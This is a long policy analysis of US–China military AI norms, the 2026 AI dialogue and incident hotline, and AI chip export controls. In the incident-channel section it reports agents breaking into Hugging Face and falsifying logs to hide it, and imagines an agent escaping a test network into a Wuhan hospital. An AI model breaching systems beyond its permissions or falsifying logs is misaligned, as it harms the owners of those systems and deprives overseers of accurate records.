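In February 2023, weeks after the Pentagon updated its directive, the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it hoped other governments would adopt. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the main commitments. States should review AI systems for compliance with international law, build auditable systems, reduce unintended bias, maintain acceptable levels of human judgment and training, and test for safety. The declaration is not binding and largely restated existing American policy, so it required Washington to change about as little as the Lima sentence did.

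No other country publicly signed the first version of the Political Declaration. More than 50 joined a revised version that November, including Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). China did not join. More than half of the signatories were European, and Beijing may have seen the declaration as one more American coalition.

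The revision also dropped the norms on nuclear weapons, which had called for human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out. Removing them may have made the text easier to sign. But Biden met Xi at Woodside the same month, and his government then spent a year asking China to accept a narrower version of the principle it had removed.

The two countries have also had the chance to endorse common texts at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At The Hague in February 2023, both joined about 60 countries in a modest call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" and China declined. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, neither signed. Only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted that summit's 20 principles, according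 to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report. (The report counts China out at The Hague as well, which seems to be an error.)

The principles at A Coruña included sharing information on national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". The United States had been publishing its weapons review rules for more than a decade, so it would have given up little by accepting this. Its refusal to sign may have had little to do with China. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, and Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Still, the United States had endorsed the previous text, so China could reasonably have expected it to sign again and may have viewed its refusal unfavorably.

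### What changed in 2026

A month before A Coruña, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's new AI strategy, a memorandum that called for an "AI-first" fighting force across the department. It made rapid AI adoption a higher priority but did not repeal Directive 3000.09, which Pentagon officials were still citing in June. The larger changes to the rules came afterwards.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. The doctrine says that in current practice a human initiates actions, but the chapter foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The document is unclassified, but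 the Pentagon did not release it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

This may reassure China less than ordinary secrecy would. Chinese analysts can compare an eight-year-old public text with press reports of a newer one, and they have reason to believe a passage the Pentagon did not intend them to read. The chapter is a forecast, not an order, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If the Pentagon had published the doctrine, readers in Beijing could at least have read the warnings alongside the forecast.

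In June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggested in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, though Beijing can't be certain of that after the unpublished change to the targeting doctrine.

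Trump's memorandum also revoked the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the October 2024 framework, which banned removing humans from nuclear decisions. The policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024 is unaffected, and nothing in Trump's memorandum suggests that he wants machines to make such decisions. It requires AI to be controllable and repeatedly stresses the chain of command. But the administration appears to have withdrawn a public ban, and it ordered a classified annex that China can't read. Trump also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in the memorandum, although China had asked major powers in a 2021 position paper not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

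The Political Declaration's status is harder to establish, because a non-binding text can lapse without anyone revoking it. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, but did not mention it in the June memorandum. That omission and the refusal at A Coruña suggest that Washington has lost interest in recruiting more signatories.

Some of the year's changes are less significant than they look. In September, for example, Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should now take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and that one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The order does not change the rules for using these weapons. Most of the weapons are defensive,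 and many would fall under the directive's exemptions anyway.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance. For a report published in October, it surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 posts as of February. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but the report was probably the most credible American disclosure of the year because the Pentagon did not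 control it.

### Xiao Qian's reply to Melanie Sisson

In an essay in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing explains what she thinks the United States and China need before they can govern military AI together (Xiao, 2025). She is replying to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Sisson wanted to rank the ways AI could start a military crisis, and the possible responses, so that the two governments could decide which to govern first. She acknowledged that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely any category of AI-driven crisis is, and proposed three methods for drawing up the ranking.

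Xiao praises the proposal and accepts that both countries have a special responsibility in this field, but she argues that the security dilemma prevents genuine cooperation. She points to the American goal of winning the AI race, export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, which she says people in China see as efforts to contain the country's AI development and "preserve U.S. hegemony".

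Xiao does want a competition "grounded in transparency and predictability", but she never mentions Directive 3000.09 or the Political Declaration. She proposes joint measures, in which the two countries would agree on areas too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding them, exchange views on safety principles and best practices, and keep official channels open in a crisis. She calls the Lima understanding a valuable precedent and wants more work through the United Nations. Her essay suggests that rules Washington writes alone matter little compared with its chip policy, though she is only one scholar, and a Chinese officer might study the American directive closely.

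Xiao argues that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". This is partly circular, because measures such as sharing weapons rules are meant to help create that trust. The Cold War blocs also had little trust in each other when they agreed to announce their military exercises, and they kept doing so because each could see whether the other complied. Sisson's idea of starting with a particular danger therefore looks more workable than Xiao suggests, provided each side can observe the measures.

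### What an outsider could check

An observer can learn a lot about the people involved with a weapon without seeing its code. The table lists what the United States could disclose and what it could still change in secret.

| Disclosure | What an outsider could check | What could change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Length of courses, numbers of graduates, conduct of exercises | Whether troops follow their training in war |
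| Staffing | Posts, budgets, number of operators per drone | How much authority the operators have |
| Command procedures | Who takes part in an exercise and how long approval takes | A secret order that lets the software act alone |
| Weapons reviews | Numbers approved and refused, if published | Whether the current software matches the approved version |
| Limits on targets written into software | Almost nothing | The limit itself, overnight |

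Counting operators can expose a false claim of human control. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the United States says a person approves every attack by a swarm of 200 drones. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes in battle, the swarm needs 100 decisions a minute. An operator who studies each image for 30 seconds can make two a minute, so the swarm needs 50 operators. If Chinese observers saw only five at an exercise, they would know that people could be approving at most a tenth of the attacks. But seeing 50 would not prove the claim, because the software might attack without waiting for their approval.

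Training is also slow to reverse. Officers who have always practised approving each target would probably do badly at first if they had to supervise a swarm that chose its own, and retraining thousands of them would be hard to hide. An American government that planned to let swarms choose targets would therefore set back its own plans by training officers to approve each one.

The Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms to correct dangerous behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also means that engineers could quickly remove a software restriction that Washington had shown to Beijing. The directive would require new reviews for a substantial change, but Pentagon officials would decide whether the change was substantial, and China would not learn of their decision.

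The Pentagon keeps some of the records an inspector would need. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. These records are for the department's own risk assessment. Even if Washington shared them, China would still need to confirm that the weapon ran the recorded software.

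The two countries would also have to agree on what they were counting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In UN talks, China has used a much narrower definition than the Pentagon's, under which a weapon is autonomous only if it cannot be stopped once it has started. The United States could therefore declare a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch as autonomous, while China could honestly leave the same kind of drone out of its declaration.

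In 2026 most of what outsiders could observe pointed towards expansion. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Army then ordered new autonomous formations, more specialist careers in robotics and faster fielding of several systems, including autonomous fires, by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. China can follow all of this through budgets, appointments and recruitment. It can also read that the responsible-AI office had seven empty posts that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill.

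Congress could make some of the restraints on military AI as visible as its expansion. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law, require the Pentagon to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress, and bar it from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update of the directive, told NOTUS that such legislation could make a difference. Publishing a version of the incident reports would also give Beijing evidence of how the rules work in practice.

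The Pentagon could also publish operator numbers and training standards for the new command before it opens. Hegseth's order allows until October 2027 to prepare for the command, which still needs a decision by the president. But work has begun. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued new guidance two months after Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon could add such standards more easily now than after it has trained and staffed the force.

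## The US–China dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting incidents

In official talks, Chinese officials can ask Americans directly what terms such as "appropriate" mean in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and either side can explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. The United States and China have started such talks on AI twice, through diplomats and security officials in 2024 and through their trade negotiators in 2026.

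### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks between the United States and China on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

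The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments saw the risks of advanced AI and what they were doing about them. They told reporters beforehand that they were not offering technical cooperation and would not negotiate over restrictions on technology exports. China wanted to discuss those restrictions and to make the United Nations the main forum for governing AI. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

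According to the Chinese summary of Sullivan's talks in Beijing that August, the two governments would hold a second round of the AI dialogue at a suitable time, but none followed. The reasons are partly guesswork. Washington had excluded the subject China cared about most, so Beijing had little to gain from meeting again, and in the autumn neither government knew who would be US president in January. American officials were also still negotiating the sentence on nuclear weapons for the Lima meeting.

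In 2025 the two governments held no official round of talks on AI. Trump's officials met their Chinese counterparts repeatedly that year, but mostly to discuss tariffs, export controls and rare earths. Xi did name AI as a possible area for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October.

### The trade negotiators take over

The talks resumed in New York on Sunday, 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for a few hours to discuss AI, trade and rare earths. Beforehand, Bessent said that the United States still led in AI but was willing to discuss shared risks and how to keep the two countries' systems from diverging, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. Bessent expected to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and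 closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers.

Beijing did not seem eager to talk about AI's dangers. Guancha also reports that in the same week, China's foreign ministry rejected American AI companies' calls for slower development and warned against spreading panic. A government that suspects the United States of trying to hold it back has reason to wonder whether American warnings about AI are part of that effort.

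According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told CNBC that he had nevertheless agreed with He in New York on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted to start work on protocols for the main risks, and named runaway agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and escape their developers' control) and non-state actors.

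Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations. They had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside those consultations. The new arrangement has the advantage that Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and they meet regularly on business that neither government can neglect. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI. Mint reports that the two countries extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months, so it will lapse in January 2027 unless they renew it.

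### What each government announced in September

After Xi's visit ended, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", with the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Xinhua's mention of benefits is a small but real difference between the two accounts. China has long wanted the agenda to include access to the technology as well as its dangers, and talks about benefits could easily return to the subject of chips.

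The two governments also disagreed mildly about what to call the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's own post said only that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied such an agreement, replying that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, Mint reports. Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence".

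Beijing replied politely but made no commitments. The name "superintelligence" would matter if it appeared in the rules of the incident channel, because researchers ordinarily use it for a system that surpasses people in every field. If the channel were limited to such systems, there might be no incidents to report, but if it covered all AI, it would include every chatbot malfunction. Whatever they call the technology, the two governments need to define which incidents the channel covers.

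### What an incident channel needs

A channel for reporting AI incidents is of little use unless the two countries have agreed when to use it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what they would have to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for them to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. People on the Chinese side of the talks told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss the specifics in November.

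American experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would produce more notices and give the staff practice, but expose more of each country's failures. Under Chan's, the channel might go unused for years and then be used for the first time in an emergency.

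Melanie Sisson, whose proposals on military AI appeared earlier, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the country where the agent was running can notify the other. A government won't announce an attack it ordered, so for attacks the channel is mainly useful for asking questions and warning about criminals or terrorists. Sisson said that if an incident involved nuclear command and control, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

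Triolo thought technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies would have to run the channel. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. That department also enforces the chip controls, so Chinese officials might hesitate to send it details of a failure at a Chinese laboratory.

Neither government can notify the other of an incident it doesn't know about, so, as Triolo pointed out, both would first need rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a break-in that hurts nobody might not count as a critical safety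 incident. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report a serious cyber incident, but they apply to the operator under attack, not to the developer of the AI agent responsible. China could therefore learn of an intrusion long before Washington knew that an American company had caused it.

The federal government looks unlikely to adopt reporting rules soon. Trump said at the November summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act before the federal government and build trust in the meantime. California can require companies to report incidents to state officials, but it can't commit the United States to telling Beijing about them.

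The United States and China already belong to a convention that deals with much the same problem. Governments drew it up after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it requires them to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could spread harmful radiation across a border. They must report the accident's time, place and nature, and what they know of its cause and of the radiation released, but they don't have to share the reactor's design. A government can mark information as confidential, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI channel could similarly require only the information that the other country needs to protect itself.

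### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Such cases have already happened between friendly countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. It also reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a way onto the internet, tries a list of stolen passwords and enters the records system of a large hospital in Wuhan. Within hours the hospital's booking system fails. Chinese investigators find traffic from an American data centre and a program that moves through the network faster than any person could. The intrusion could be a crime, an American intelligence agency's test of Chinese defences, or an accident,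 and the evidence looks much the same to the investigators in each case.

With a working channel, the company's engineers would notice the escape, stop the agent and preserve its logs. They would report to a US agency, whose technical staff would decide that unauthorised access to a foreign hospital passes the agreed threshold. Within a day, the agency would send its Chinese counterpart a first notice. The notice would give the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used, the systems it entered, whether the agent was still running and how to find any software it left behind. A second notice some weeks later would explain the cause.

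The notice would not need to contain the model, its training methods or the prompts from the test. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, it is harder to decide whether to describe the flaw. China needs to know about it to secure its hospitals, but American hospitals may have the same flaw, and a Chinese intelligence agency could exploit it before they repaired it. A sensible rule might be to tell the software's maker at once and give China a temporary way to block the attack. Both sides would also need to promise not to publish a notice or treat it as an admission of guilt, because reporting might stop if the first honest report led to sanctions on the company.

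China would still have to decide whether to believe the notice, since an American spy agency caught in the hospital's network could also blame a runaway agent. Timing helps here. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that Chinese investigators would put the chance of an accident at 30%, and that Washington reports 80% of real accidents. A spy agency would rarely alert a target that had noticed nothing, so say that it would send a false accident report in advance 10% of the time. A notice that arrives before China discovers the intrusion then raises the chance of an accident to:

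(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 77%

Once China has complained, the spies need an excuse, and they might claim an accident 60% of the time. The same notice then raises the estimated chance of an accident only to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%. Such a late notice is weak evidence, whereas an early warning is persuasive because a guilty government would seldom give one.

The Hugging Face case suggests that early warnings will be difficult. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. If the target had been Chinese, an American notice would have come too late to be very convincing. The false logs are also a problem, because a company whose agents have tampered with their own records may unknowingly send Beijing an inaccurate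 account.

Assigning responsibility is also awkward. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said laboratories must answer for their own conduct. That is reasonable for an American regulator, but officials in Wuhan might not care much about the difference between an American company and the American government, particularly if the company also worked for the Pentagon.

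The channel could also close in a crisis. China has cut off talks before to show displeasure, suspending several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Technical staff may find it easier than ministers to stay in touch, since a routine notice about a hospital doesn't look like a concession.

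### Bessent's speech and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes him as saying "firmly and unequivocally" that Washington's objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple". He meant that the United States would reduce its dependence on China where it saw danger, without breaking off economic relations.

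He said the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He confirmed the plan for a direct channel to report serious incidents and warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

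The exchange on testing was his most substantial addition. If American and Chinese laboratories tested for the same dangers before release, fewer agents would escape, and engineers on both sides could learn from each other's failures without revealing how they built their models. But some tests are sensitive. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid, for example, contains much of what an attacker would want to know, so it would be safer for officials to share what kinds of danger they test for than to share the tests.

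He did not promise that the United States would do less of anything. The new chip restrictions followed six days later, The Straits Times reports. They show that "de-risk" ruled out little, since Washington could describe almost any such restriction as a way to reduce risk.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not defined the safeguards they discussed at the Shenzhen summit, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Realitatea's Romanian summary of the interview. That left the safeguards to be defined in the next round of the dialogue.

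Bessent had said in September that officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, and VOA expected the meeting around the time of the summit there. On 24 November, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the meeting through the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or what it produced.

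Expectations were modest. Sisson told VOA that she did not expect a breakthrough, and Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argued that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both governments cautious about cooperating.

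### What talks can reassure China about

If Beijing mistakes an escaped AI agent for an American cyberattack, it may retaliate against a country that meant it no harm. A prompt and accurate notice through the incident channel makes that mistake less likely. The channel is useful even if each government believes the worst about the other's ambitions. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to trust each other's intentions to set up a hotline in 1963 or to agree in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents.

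The channel reveals little about American intentions, because a United States that planned to subordinate China would be just as keen to avoid an accidental war. It might be even keener, because it would expect to win by waiting. If American systems pulled far ahead, Washington could promptly report every escaped agent, and Beijing would know that the incident at the hospital in Wuhan had been an accident, but Washington could still use its lead to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan.

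China could learn more from talks if Washington disclosed things that a government seeking dominance would prefer to hide. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and that American companies disclose more. Shared terms should be fairly easy to accept, since they match what Bessent and the Chinese commentators wanted from the dialogue. Further disclosure is more demanding. Regular disclosure of what the most advanced American systems can do, and how they have failed, would make it harder to build a large lead in secret.

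The proposal would also favour China, and American officials would object. CICIR has long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so the officials would assume that its spies would see whatever the companies disclosed to Beijing. Yet by Yoder's argument, this imbalance would make the disclosure informative, because a government that wanted dominance would have more to lose by it than one that did not. Beijing could make the proposal easier to accept by offering the same disclosure from Chinese companies, but the American concession would then reveal less about US intentions.

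Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests what developers must do before they release a system as a more balanced next topic. If both countries required the same safety tests and published which models had passed, each could see some of what the other's companies were doing. But such rules would probably apply to products on sale, and a government that wanted to use AI against a rival would not need to release it. Beijing would still learn nothing about models that American intelligence agencies or the Pentagon kept for themselves.

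## Narrower export controls on AI chips

Chinese officials have objected to American chip controls at almost every meeting on AI, including the one in Geneva where Washington refused to negotiate over them. Relaxing the controls would address Beijing's main complaint. The United States has tried this twice, with the H20 chip in 2025 and the much more powerful H200 a few months later. Chinese companies bought few H20s, and Beijing held up most H200 deliveries.

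The Biden administration had promised that the controls would be narrow. It called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that the United States would protect only a few technologies, but strictly. The researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks recommended the idea in 2018 as an alternative to broad restrictions on dealings with China, and Jake Sullivan adopted it as national security adviser. In April 2023 he described the chip controls as tailored measures and denied that they were a "technology blockade". A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had said that Washington did not intend its national security measures to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation.

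The promise to restrict only a small set of products was more useful to Beijing than a general assurance of goodwill, because Chinese officials could count the restricted products each year and see whether the list stayed short.

But Sullivan had already announced a different aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough, and that it had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The two statements are compatible, since one is about how many technologies the United States restricts and the other is about how far ahead it wants to be in each. But the same AI chips also help hospitals read scans and factories run robots. If the United States keeps China as far behind as possible in these chips, it holds back part of China's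 economy, and a Chinese official can't tell whether that damage is the purpose or a side effect.

### How the yard grew

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The rules applied to a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

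A year later BIS closed that gap. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says BIS replaced its test of data exchange with one of performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. The new rules also covered less capable chips and more kinds of chip-making equipment, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through middlemen. In December 2024 BIS tightened the rules again and blacklisted 140 more organisations. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) says the purpose was to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons, AI and other computing with military uses.

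Companies look for gaps in any limit, and a government that wants the limit to work has to close them. A United States seeking security rather than dominance would therefore have widened the rules too, so the widening does not prove bad faith.

The Biden administration's last rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, announced a week before it left office in January 2025, is harder to reconcile with a small yard. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to Allied rationing in the First World War. Close allies would have almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would face caps on computing power, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have no access. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from that month, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich said that the administration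 was worried about chips reaching China but was also asking how to keep leadership in AI inside the United States. The second concern is about America's rank in the world, which is much closer to Sullivan's "lead" than to his "yard".

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This relieved the countries in the middle group, but not China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS also warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating American export rules.

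### The H20, banned in April 2025 and allowed in July

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, with about a seventh of the computing speed of its best chip at the time. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Sales stopped, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself and promised the licences. In August Trump and Nvidia agreed that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

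Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the reversal. He said the chip was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exporting rare earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and stressed that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best product.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" through which outsiders could track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied it. The authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and press reports said Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior officials. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to October, when it could legally sell them again, it sold about $50 million worth.

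The security questions may have been a pretext for helping Huawei, but they had some basis in American politics. In May 2025 members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking in advanced chips to help catch smugglers. For Chinese buyers, the bill meant that an American chip in a Chinese data centre might one day report its location to the United States. Such tracking would make Congress see exports as safer, but it would also make the chips less acceptable to Beijing.

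### The H200, licensed from January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. They use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H20, which the first concession covered, scores about 2,400, while the H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much.

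The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would deny licenses to export these chips to China, but it now reviews each application on its merits. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

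By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). But many had not reached their buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

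Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, far more than it had earned from the H20 a year earlier. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. She had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board, which Trump had lobbied, reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Whatever the company's reason, the halt shows that a concession on chips can fail even if Washington licenses the sales, because the seller can decline to make them.

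### Selling dependence

The official reasons for the H200 sales were not much more comforting to China than Lutnick's had been. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The published rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and BIS wrote that its conditions would help keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. In November Trump called the chips he had allowed China to buy "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

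A United States seeking dominance would have had good reason to approve these sales. It would collect a quarter of the revenue, slow Huawei down by keeping Chinese programmers writing for Nvidia's software, and still have better chips for its own companies. The approvals were therefore not a costly signal, because they were about as attractive to a state that wanted to subordinate China as to one that did not.

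Dependence on American chips would also give Washington leverage over China. If a Chinese company built its AI systems around Nvidia chips for five years, it might need two more years to move them to Huawei's. In any dispute during that time, including one over Taiwan, Washington could threaten to cut off new chips and software updates. Chinese buyers saw how quickly this could happen in April 2025, when the H20 went from legal to unavailable within days. Accepting the chips would therefore give China more to lose if the United States turned out to seek dominance, so Beijing would need more confidence in American intentions before it relaxed.

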